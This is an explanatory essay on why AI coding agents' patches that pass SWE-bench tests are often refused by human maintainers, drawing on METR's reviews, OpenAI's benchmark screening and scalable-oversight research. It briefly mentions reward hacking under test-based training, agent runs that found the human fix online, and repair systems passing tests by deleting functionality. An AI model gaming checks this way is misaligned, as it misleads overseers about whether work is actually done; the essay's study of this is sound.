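# The gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers in AI-written code

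## How AI-written code is graded, and where the expert comes in

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can work on a software project with little human help. Researchers usually grade these agents automatically. The agent gets a description of a problem in an existing program and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. An automated grader then runs tests on the changed program and marks the patch as passed or failed. But in actual software projects, a person called a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in 2026 that maintainers would refuse about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

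The difference between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers matters because AI companies publish test scores as evidence of how well their models program, and safety researchers sometimes use tests in place of human experts in experiments on supervising AI. In both cases, what a pass means depends on where the tests come from.

### From bug report to merged code

Much open-source software is hosted on GitHub, a site that stores each project's code and its history in a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a written report that others can answer. Someone, often a volunteer, writes a patch and submits it as a pull request, or PR. Maintainers read the PR, comment on it, and may ask for changes. They then either close it or merge it, which adds the patch to the project's main code.

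*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a fix to scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, that was later turned into a benchmark task for AI agents. A user had reported that one function accepted an argument named `copy` but ignored it, because the code inside set the value itself. The report ended by asking whether the user had missed something, so it was unclear whether this was a bug. A developer could have made the argument work or deleted it, but the PR that resolved the issue kept it for the time being and added a warning that `copy` was unused and would be removed in version 0.24. The exact wording of the warning came out of the discussion on the PR. The fix came with a test, a short piece of code that calls the function with `copy` and checks that the warning appears word for word.

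### How SWE-bench turns a merged fix into a graded task

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, is built from merged PRs that include their own tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 PRs from 12 popular Python repositories and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they added the PR's tests to the repository as it stood before the fix and ran them, then added the rest of the PR and ran them again. They kept the PRs where at least one test went from failing to passing and the code installed and ran without errors, which left 2,294 tasks.

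Each task has two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the repository. It never sees the tests or the golden patch, which is the human-written fix that the project merged.

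The scoring rule can be written in notation taken mostly from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). Let R be the repository before the fix, X\* the golden patch and T\* the tests. Every test in T\* passes on R ∘ X\*, the repository with the golden patch applied. An agent's patch X earns the point if and only if every test in T\* also passes on R ∘ X. There is no partial credit. X doesn't have to resemble X\*, so an agent may solve the problem in its own way, which Jimenez and colleagues count as an advantage. But the score depends only on what the program does with X applied, not on the text of X.

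In 60% of the tasks, a single fail-to-pass test determines whether the agent has fixed the problem, while the other 40% have two or more. A median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour has not broken. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code.

Jimenez and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable work, because code from models was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code from people. They had read 11 model outputs closely and found that the models wrote primitive Python, made little use of what was already in the repository and paid little attention to its style, while many golden patches also tidied the surrounding code and prevented later problems. Eleven outputs from 2023, when the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks, are weak evidence about agents now. Other benchmarks have since adopted the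 format. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors for other programming languages, for issues that contain images and for longer tasks.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

An invented example makes the possible errors concrete. Suppose a shop's program has a function that turns text into a price, and an issue reports that it crashes on "1,200". An agent submits a one-line patch that strips the comma before the conversion:

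`text = text.replace(",", "", 1)`

The final 1 makes Python remove only the first comma. The hidden test inputs "1,200", and the patch passes because it returns 1200. But the program still crashes when a customer types "1,200,000". This is a false positive, meaning the grader accepts a patch it should have rejected.

Without the stray 1, the patch is correct. But suppose the human developer, while fixing the commas, also reworded the error message for text that isn't a price, and the hidden test checks for that exact wording. The issue never mentioned the message, so the correct patch fails. This is a false negative, in which the grader rejects a patch it should have accepted. Human reviewers make both kinds of error too. A maintainer in a hurry could easily merge the version with the stray 1.

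Researchers were finding incorrect patches that passed tests well before language models wrote code. In the 2010s, the field of automated program repair built systems that generated many candidate patches and kept those that passed the project's tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) called a patch "plausible" if it gave the right output on every input in the test suite, and distinguished this from being correct. They rechecked the patches that earlier papers had reported for three such systems. Most were not even plausible, because of mistakes in the original evaluations, and the overwhelming majority were not correct. Qi and colleagues also showed that most of the accepted patches amounted to deleting some functionality, which passes as long as no test covers it. *Automatic Repair of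 Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a similar check of 84 test-passing patches for Java programs, in which the researchers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. Those rates do not carry over to present agents, since the older systems used the tests to guide their search, whereas SWE-bench hides them. In this literature, "correct" also refers only to behaviour. *ComPass* (2026) still defines a correct patch as one semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, which leaves open whether anyone would want to maintain it.

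### What the 2024 screening was for

OpenAI investigated the opposite error. It used SWE-bench to track how far its models could act autonomously, and it suspected that the benchmark underestimated them. It identified three faults: some tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue, some issues were too vague for an agent to know what to do, and some tests failed whatever the agent wrote because the software environment was hard to set up reliably. The scikit-learn task has the first two faults. The issue doesn't mention a warning, but the test requires one exact message, and the agent cannot read the discussion that produced it.

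For the screening, 93 developers with Python experience examined 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including those with other defects, 68.3% of the tasks were removed. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. The score of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of equal difficulty, so a shift towards easier tasks does not fully explain the increase.

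All three faults make good patches fail rather than letting bad ones through. The developers had no scale for tests that were too lenient, only a free-text field where they could mention, for instance, that a test was easy to game. One task they rated as faultless comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where a function crashed on a particular expression. The test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. Every valid fix will pass, which is all the developers were rating, but a broken fix might pass too, because the test tries only one expression.

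The developers were also not necessarily experts in the repositories whose tasks they rated, though OpenAI gave them time to get acquainted, and their two rating scales did not cover whether a project would merge the patches that passed its tests. "Verified" therefore means that a capable agent has a fair chance of passing. Even this was only partly true, since OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests had survived the screening.

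### What a maintainer weighs besides behaviour

A test runs the code on inputs that someone chose and compares the outcome with what that person expected. A maintainer cares about the outcome too, but also has to maintain the code afterward. The maintainer therefore also considers whether the patch is confined to the problem, whether the next contributor can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it comes with documentation and tests of its own.

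METR's *Research Update*, an early comparison of the two kinds of grading, turns such concerns into a checklist of five failures: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, breaches of the project's formatting or typing rules, and a catch-all for code that is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain. METR counts a patch as mergeable, meaning that a maintainer could merge it without substantial further work, only if it has none of the five. The project's hidden tests help check core functionality but detect almost none of the other failures. Under SWE-bench's rule, for example, an agent that writes no tests isn't penalized, because the grader uses its own.

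One of METR's tasks was to add a function to stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The function should extract part of a string, counting each visible character as one unit, even when the computer stores it as several characters, as it does with a family emoji. The human developer's 26 test cases cover ordinary words, Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with skin tones, negative positions and positions past the end. The developer's function doesn't start with type checks, but the agent's version first checks the type of each of its three arguments and throws an error if one is wrong. It also defines a second function to do part of the work. No test case passes in an argument of the wrong type, so the tests can't show whether the checks belong there, but a maintainer who knows how the library's other functions behave could judge that.

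Projects hold code to different standards, so one project can accept a patch that another would reject. METR took its tasks from two large, mature repositories with hundreds of contributors, and notes that many software projects have lower standards for documentation and testing.

This complicates the definition of a false positive. A patch to the price function might strip every comma correctly but do so in ten lines that duplicate a helper the project already has. It would give the right answer on every input, but a maintainer would send it back. Passing this patch is a false positive if a pass means the code is fit to merge, but not if it only means the code works.

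### Sandwiching, and the temptation to let tests play the expert

The maintainer has a counterpart in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that experiments on this problem are difficult because AI systems that broadly exceed human abilities do not exist yet, and if they did, people would struggle to check the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed getting round this by choosing a task at which a model already beats ordinary people but still falls short of specialists. The method is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

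The ordinary people act as overseers. They try to get reliable work out of the model, and to become justifiably confident that they have, without help from experts or anything experts have written. At the end of each round, the experts judge how well the overseers did. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. The overseers are in the position everyone would be in with a much stronger AI, and the experts are included so that researchers can find the overseers' mistakes in the laboratory.

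In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers would first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program would then look for a procedure that gets equally good functions from the model. On a real repository, the overseer could be a weaker model or a programmer who has never seen the project, and the natural expert is the maintainer.

Experts are expensive, though, and Bowman and colleagues did without them in their first experiment. They gave people multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, participants with the assistant averaged 75% correct, against 57% on their own and 66% for the model at its best. The questions came with an answer key, so no specialist had to mark the results. The researchers call this approach "Labels in Place of Experts" and acknowledge that without experts they could not measure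 as precisely how good the work might have been. They also list the reliance on unambiguous multiple-choice questions among the study's limits.

Experimenters who study oversight of code can use a repository's tests as an answer key. The tests already exist, run quickly without manual review, and were written by people who understood the project. They are less complete than the key to a multiple-choice question, which covers every possible answer because there are only four. A test suite covers only the inputs that its writers thought of and, occasionally, the wording of a warning.

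Cotra wanted tasks for which no simple program can check whether the work is good, because those tasks are hard to supervise. If tests are enough to show that code is good, programming is a doubtful choice of task, although an experimenter can still recreate some of the difficulty by hiding the tests from the overseer. If tests aren't enough, someone has to review the code as a maintainer would at the end of the experiment.

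## What maintainers said about patches that passed

METR has twice run projects' own tests on patches from AI agents and then had people review the patches. In August 2025, its staff reviewed 15 patches using a checklist. Four had passed the tests, but the staff thought none of those four was ready to merge. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four working maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches along with some human-written ones. This second study found that maintainers would refuse about half of passing patches.

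### A first look at 18 issues

METR began the first study because two of its own results conflicted. It had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, succeeds about half the time on tasks that tests can grade and that would take a person an hour. But in a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though many of their tasks were about that long. METR suspected that models are much better at the work that tests can score than at the rest of what a project needs.

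To check, METR took 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib, the JavaScript library with the string-slicing task, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs for tests. The original developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average. METR picked issues whose human-written PRs included tests, starting with the shortest. For each one, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet basic tools and a working development environment but hid the tests. The agent also had internet access, and METR threw out several runs in which it found the human developer's PR on GitHub.

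The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR then drew one run per issue at random for review. Its staff had time for 15 of the 18, of which four had passed. They marked each patch for the five failures on METR's checklist:

| Failure | Among 11 runs that failed the tests | Among 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 11 | 1 |
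| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 (of 9 that needed any) | 3 |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Linting means running a program that flags style breaches and likely mistakes. All 15 patches had at least three of the five failures, so none was mergeable. The tests were a good guide to core functionality, which was faulty in all 11 failing runs and only one passing run. The other four failures seemed about as common in passing runs as in failing ones, though there were too few runs to be sure.

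Two of the patches show that passing the tests is only loosely connected to meeting the rest of the checklist. The string-slicing function passed all its tests, and METR judged that it behaved identically to the human version. But the agent had written its own counting code when the library already had a function for that, its type checks were redundant, and the patch had all four of the other failures. METR found no formatting or readability problems in the agent's patch for Hypothesis, but it failed two of the tests. Hypothesis produces example values for a given type, and users can register their own rule for producing them. The agent added support for type aliases, which are alternative names for a type, but its code ignored any rule that a user had registered for an alias.

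A third patch, for a standard library function that runs a piece of code on each element of a list, left the reviewer unsure what the right behaviour was. The agent's version skipped empty positions and returned the original list, whereas the human's returned nothing. The issue didn't specify what to do in either case, and no test covered them.

METR also estimated how much human work it would take to make the patches mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 patches and 26 minutes for those that had passed, with a minimum of 15 minutes. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average, so a passing patch still left about a third of the work to do. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff compared each patch with the human PR and did not ask the original authors. The number of failures is a poor guide to the remaining work. The string-slicing function had more failures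 than any other passing patch, yet METR thought it would take 15 minutes to fix.

Zero out of four is weak evidence about passing patches in general. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, four refusals in a row would still happen one time in 16. The staff also weren't the projects' maintainers. They didn't apply the checklist to any human-written patches, so it is unclear how many of those would have met it. Some of the failures may be due to the prompt, which told the agent to test its work and run any linting steps the project had, but didn't ask for documentation. METR did little to tune the agent and says that project-specific prompts with good examples might narrow the gap. It also selected issues with many good tests, and such issues may be more clearly defined than most.

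### Bringing in the maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard for agents. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality.

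The AI patches came from earlier benchmark runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of the patches METR submitted for review, 265 had passed the tests: 30 by the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 by Claude 4 Opus, 61 by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 63 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests had rejected good work. It found that they had for one issue out of 27. METR also gave the same maintainers 47 golden patches, covering about half of the issues, chosen at random, to see how they treat human work.

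These tasks were much smaller than those in the August study. The golden patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the earlier PRs, and METR warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

METR put each patch on GitHub, in a private copy of the repository as it stood at the time of the issue. It asked the maintainers to review the patches as they would real PRs, and either accept them or request changes. When they requested changes, they said whether the main reason was that the patch didn't correctly resolve the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was of poor quality. They also explained the decision in their own words and estimated how far the patch had got towards a mergeable PR, from 0 to 100%. METR also asked how long the review had taken, how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, and how confident they were.

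The reviews differed from real ones in two ways that METR explained to the maintainers. The first was that they had no continuous integration (CI), the automatic checks that a project runs on every PR. These usually include the tests and a linter, but METR couldn't keep them working on old versions of the repositories. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, but a maintainer who suspected a bug had to judge by reading the code. It is unclear which way this shifted the results, because some maintainers may have rejected patches that a test run would have cleared, while others may have trusted the grader and looked less closely.

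The other difference clearly favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. In the August study, all four passing patches had inadequate tests, so if the maintainers had judged tests as usual, it could have led them to reject many more patches. METR also removed debugging files the agents had left behind.

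METR told the maintainers that some patches were written by humans, but not which ones. A later survey, though it asked only about hypothetical changes, suggests that an AI label could have counted against the patches. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed CI, once for a human-written change and once for an AI-generated one. For changes that only added tests, 81 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version and 39 were more willing. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. The survey found no evidence that the difference was smaller among more experienced reviewers.

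METR doesn't rule out that the maintainers could guess which patches were AI-written. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might have remembered a golden patch because it was already part of the project. Either would probably have widened the gap. But the maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the golden patches, which makes it unlikely that they usually recognised them as work their project had already accepted.

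### How large the gap is

METR compared two scores for each model. The test score is the share of its patches that passed the automated grader. The merge score is the share that passed and that a maintainer then accepted. A patch that failed the tests counts as refused even if a maintainer would have accepted it, so before any adjustment the merge score can't be higher than the test score. METR considers this rule fair because OpenAI's screening had already removed many tests that reject valid fixes, and because correcting for the few wrong rejections it found gave similar results.

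The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches. METR calls this the golden baseline and treats it as a measure of how much review decisions vary, although some rejections may have been for real faults or because a project's standards had changed. METR then divides each model's merge score by the baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning the same reviewers accepted its patches half as often as the golden patches. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because every golden patch passes the tests.

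Across the five models, the test score averaged 34.9 percentage points above the raw merge score and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. The standard error of the adjusted gap is 2.7 points, so chance variation in which patches the agents produced is very unlikely to explain it.

The two gaps also make it possible to work out the averages behind them. Write g for the average test score and m for the average raw merge score, both in percent. Then:

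g − m = 34.9

g − m / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m / 0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23 and g is about 58. The agents therefore passed the tests about 58% of the time, and maintainers would have merged about 23% of their patches, or roughly four in ten of those that passed. Dividing by the 0.68 baseline raises the 23% to 33%, or nearly six in ten of the patches that passed.

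"About half" is a loose summary. On these averages, maintainers refused about 60% of passing patches, and the adjusted shortfall is a little over 40%. METR says roughly half would not be merged even after the adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the refusals at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures. The difference matters when quoting the result because the adjusted figure already accounts for these maintainers also refusing a lot of human code.

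The standard error leaves out two sources of uncertainty. METR treats the 68% as exact, though it rests on only 47 patches. METR also estimates the error by resampling patches, which doesn't capture how much the result would change with different reviewers. There were only four reviewers, and the results by repository suggest that the choice of reviewer matters. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, with standard errors of four to five points. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so these data can't show whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

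Because a yes-or-no decision may have made nearly finished patches look worse than they were, METR also tried a more lenient standard. It counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to a mergeable PR. About 85% of the golden patches met this standard. METR describes the results as very similar to the main ones, though the raw gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8.

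If the maintainers gave every patch they accepted a rating of at least 80%, then the 11-point difference between the two raw gaps consists of patches that they rated that highly but still refused. These near misses would make up about a third of all refusals of passing AI patches. Among the golden patches, the maintainers accepted 68% and gave 85% a rating of at least 80%, so more than half of the refusals would be near misses. The numbers are small, since only about 15 golden patches were refused, but they suggest that the maintainers thought most of the refused AI patches needed more than minor changes.

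The maintainers also saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, so they might have become stricter after seeing a better solution, or more tired. METR had organised the reviews in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, so it could test whether patches in later waves did worse. It found no sign of an effect in either direction. The estimated change in the chance of acceptance was 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, after allowing for differences between models and between issues.

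### What the maintainers objected to

A patch can pass the tests and still fail on core functionality, as the price function with the stray 1 showed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the maintainers' refusals to basic functional errors. METR charts the maintainers' reasons without printing the percentages. One reader in mustaphah's thread *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026) on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, estimated by eye from the chart that roughly a quarter of the passing patches didn't solve their problem.

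The chart also shows only the main reason for each refusal. A maintainer who refuses a patch because it doesn't work may have disliked the style as well, so the chart probably understates how often the code was poor.

Simon Ritter of Azul, a Java platform company, told LeadDev that few patches were refused for breaking other code. This is expected, because maintainers never see patches that fail any of SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests. Ritter concluded that the passing patches work for the project. But the refusals for core functionality count against that conclusion, because in those cases the maintainer thought the patch didn't properly fix the issue. Ritter also regards many of the objections to code quality as the maintainer's opinion.

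In one published review, according to readers in mustaphah's thread, the reviewer objected to a code comment that merely repeated what the next lines do. One reader found this pedantic and thought it weakened the whole study. Another defended the reviewer, saying that such a comment tells nobody anything and that whoever changes the code later has to remember to change the comment too. A third took the objection as a sign that the reviewer had recognised the code as AI-written. This is informal commentary, but the disagreement illustrates the problem with the chart's category of quality objections, which counts an objection to an extra line that anyone could delete the same as an objection to code that will be a burden for years.

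The mix of reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of patches that maintainers accepted rose a lot, but so did the number that passed the tests despite faulty core functionality. If the maintainers were right about those patches, some of the improvement in the test score came from code that didn't work correctly.

Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted barely more of its work. METR still describes this as progress because many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. That progress is hard to see from acceptance alone, though it is smaller than the test scores alone suggest.

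Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5, which came out at about the same time, was much weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models, according to METR. The two had nearly the same test score, with 63 and 61 passing patches in the review, but the maintainers' objections to their code differed considerably. The comparison covers only three projects and four reviewers, so it doesn't establish how the two models rank in general.

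### What METR says the results don't cover

The agents had one attempt at each issue and never saw the reviews. Human developers can usually revise a PR after reviewers object, and the golden patches had already been through that process when the projects merged them. METR therefore warns against treating the result as an equal comparison between people and AI. It also says the gap isn't necessarily a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It thinks better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and feedback used to get a model's best performance, could probably solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards, though it didn't test this.

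METR criticizes what it calls a naive reading of benchmarks, in which a test score of 60% means that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. It does not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. METR suspects that people make the same mistake with other benchmarks when they apply them to human workflows, but it has data from only part of one benchmark and one set of tools for running the agents. Epoch's scores with those tools were somewhat lower than the ones model developers reported. METR guesses that better tools would have raised the test and merge scores about equally, but leaves the question open.

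The review setting was also artificial, because the issues were old, the maintainers had no CI, and their decisions didn't affect the real project. METR adds that maintainers' standards could change as agents write and review more of the code. Rules meant to help future human contributors may matter less if most contributors are AIs. In the August study, METR had raised a similar possibility but thought it somewhat unlikely, because documentation, tests and clean code seem useful to anyone working on a growing project.

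The newest model in the review was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the study doesn't show how their patches would fare. METR's *Notes*, the page where it publishes rough research updates, lists no repeat of the review with newer models. Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, expects the problem to shrink quickly. The Decoder reports his argument that when AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold shortfall doesn't last long. That may be right, but it assumes that the quality of agents' code improves as fast as the abilities people usually measure. The study has only weak evidence about the trend, but if anything, it suggests that maintainer acceptance has improved more slowly than test scores.

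METR suggests a future experiment that would compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including the rounds of review. An agent that needed one more minute to delete a useless comment would score much better than one whose fix had to be rewritten from scratch, whereas the present data treat each case as one refusal.

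## Three readings of the gap

People who have written about METR's results mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about what they mean. Some conclude that test scores overstate how useful agents are and that expert acceptance should be the standard. Others blame the way researchers ran the agents, and expect better instructions and a round of feedback to close most of the gap. A third group trusts neither measure, because some sound code fails tests and maintainers rejected some code that their own projects had once merged.

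### Test scores overstate usefulness

A project benefits from a patch only once someone merges it. In August 2025, when the best models scored 70 to 75% on SWE-bench Verified, METR thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75% of real pull requests. In its 2026 study, METR advises people who forecast the effects of AI to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not as decisive.

METR explains the gap partly by the fact that a patch has to meet every requirement at once. Each failure may be easy to fix, but one is enough to keep the patch out. Suppose an agent meets each of the five requirements on METR's checklist 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about a third of its patches (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would then meet all five and be mergeable.

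Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, argues that if an agent is right 50% or even 80% of the time, developers still have to inspect everything it writes because they can't tell beforehand which patches are bad. Becker suggests that agents might have to be right 95 to 99% of the time before developers could accept their work quickly, but offers this range as a possible explanation and has not measured it. If the range is roughly right, a test score could rise from 50% to 80% without saving developers much time.

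Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. They call correctness "table stakes", the least anyone should expect, and would rather ask, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" In one of their tasks, a C++ project needed a single function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line will go there. A test of the program's current output can't catch this problem because that output is correct.

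Cognition has a commercial interest in how customers compare agents. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, has a similar interest and makes a similar argument. According to its *Senior SWE-Bench*, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, solves 29.1% of tasks when a patch has to pass both tests and quality checks. But the argument doesn't depend on either company. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) treats working code as necessary but not sufficient for a good patch, because the patch becomes part of a codebase that keeps changing.

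METR also gives a reason the gap might last. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its work passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests. Models should then improve most at whatever the checks cover. METR worries that chasing such scores could encourage reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the intended work, and could bring no matching gain in productivity. A reader in mustaphah's Hacker News thread wonders whether training ever exposes models to the consequences of a brittle design. They suggest giving models several tasks in a row on the same code, so that a poor early choice makes the later tasks harder.

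A similar experiment could test whether maintainers' objections reflect how useful the code is. If they do, a project that merged every change that passed its tests would later have more bugs and take longer to change. That needn't happen if the maintainers were just fussy. Teams that already prompt their agents carefully and give them feedback would also find the agents less useful than the test scores suggest, which needn't happen if the gap comes from how researchers ran the agents.

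### The gap comes from how researchers ran the agents

METR's agents had one attempt at each issue, no feedback and little instruction on house style. A human newcomer working that way would probably have many patches refused too. METR and others who stress this accept that the patches weren't ready to merge, but don't think the refusals prove a fixed limit on what agents can do.

On real projects, agents do get feedback, and it seems to help. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), a study of agent-written PRs, found that PRs were more likely to be merged when reviewers engaged with them. In the successful cases, the reviewer made concrete requests and the agent responded with targeted revisions. The number of revisions mattered much less. This doesn't prove that the feedback led to the merges, because reviewers may have commented on PRs that already looked promising.

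Agents' adherence to house style could probably be improved with little effort. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) explains that agents learn from many codebases with conflicting conventions and can't infer one project's rules from the little they see of it. It recommends connecting them to linters and similar tools so that they can fix style problems before submitting code. One reader in mustaphah's thread does something similar at home. His agents kept breaking a written rule about how to load scripts in a game, so he wrote a test that fails if the code contains the forbidden pattern. He reports that this works far better than giving the agents written instructions.

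Agents can also make larger changes if someone gives them detailed instructions. *CodeTaste* tests agents on 100 large refactorings that developers had made in open-source projects. Agents did reasonably well with detailed instructions and much worse when told only which part of the code needed improvement. Planning before editing helped, but they still fell far short of the developers' judgment. Readers in mustaphah's thread disagree about how much work it takes to provide such instructions. One argues that spelling out every detail takes about as long as writing the code. Another would put the instructions in a file that the agent reads before every task. Both can be right, because a project's conventions carry over from one task to the next, while the design of a particular change usually doesn't.

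The software around the model may also matter. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, attributes much of the practical progress in 2025 to harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. It criticizes METR for not testing models inside popular harnesses such as Claude Code. A commenter in *It seems totally possible that performance on messier real world tasks* doubts that commercial harnesses could raise SWE-bench scores by much. Both claims could be true, because a harness could add little to the test score and still make patches much easier to merge, but neither writer offers measurements of that.

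*METR Research Update*, a thread on the AI safety forum LessWrong about METR's 2025 study, contains a more general argument. One commenter guesses that the extra effort of turning a passing patch into a finished one grows only in proportion to the difficulty of the task, so the gap would delay progress without stopping it. The commenter compares two AI systems that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's solutions were more polished than OpenAI's, yet the commenter thinks both companies probably needed similar amounts of computing. The commenter predicts that the problem will disappear within about a year, once the same methods reach commercial models. The thread also includes the objection that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model in the 2025 study, was notorious for ignoring what users wanted. METR's later study removes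 this objection by finding the gap on average across five models.

METR raised but doubted another possibility, that maintainers' standards will stop mattering. AIs have memorized more than people, have better short-term memory, type faster and cost less, so they might manage with worse documentation and messier code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, proposes letting agents review most PRs and keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code. A reader in mustaphah's thread compares the situation to early compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Programmers who wrote such instructions by hand scoffed at the compilers' output. A weakness of the comparison is that developers rarely edit a compiler's output, because they change the source and compile it again. An agent's patch becomes part of the source,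 so the next person or AI to work on the project has to build on it.

If instructions and feedback can fix most refused patches, test scores may still be a fair guide to which model is better, even when they overstate how good it is. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard partially supports this. Gemini 3.1 Pro does far worse than GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both on tests alone and with quality checks added. Gemini 3.7 Flash passes the tests more often than GLM-5.2, 44.2% against 35.8%, but GLM-5.2 does better once the quality checks count, 17.9% against 14.7%. The percentages fit 95 runs per model, which would make GLM-5.2's lead only three runs, 17 against 14. On this evidence, tests can separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably rank models that are close together. According to OpenAI, models also do better on SWE-bench Verified problems they have seen in training,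 so part of any ranking may reflect exposure to the answers.

Researchers could test whether the way the agents were run explains the gap by repeating METR's study with the same models and issues, but giving the agents each project's guidelines and letting them respond to a round or two of review. If it does, most of the refused patches should become mergeable with little human time. If the agents need a person to redesign the patch for them, the gap at least partly reflects their ability.

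### Neither verdict is ground truth

Both of those readings largely depend on the maintainer's decision being sound, but they lead to different conclusions. A more sceptical reading is that the tests and the maintainers' judgments may both be unreliable.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* argues that the tests in a PR are meant to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. Issues and PRs are written for people who discuss them with each other, often at length, and a benchmark leaves out that discussion. The scikit-learn warning was one example. In another, from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so an agent that names its function differently fails when the tests try to load. After finding flaws in more than half of the hard tasks it audited, OpenAI stopped reporting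 SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation when an audit found similar flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

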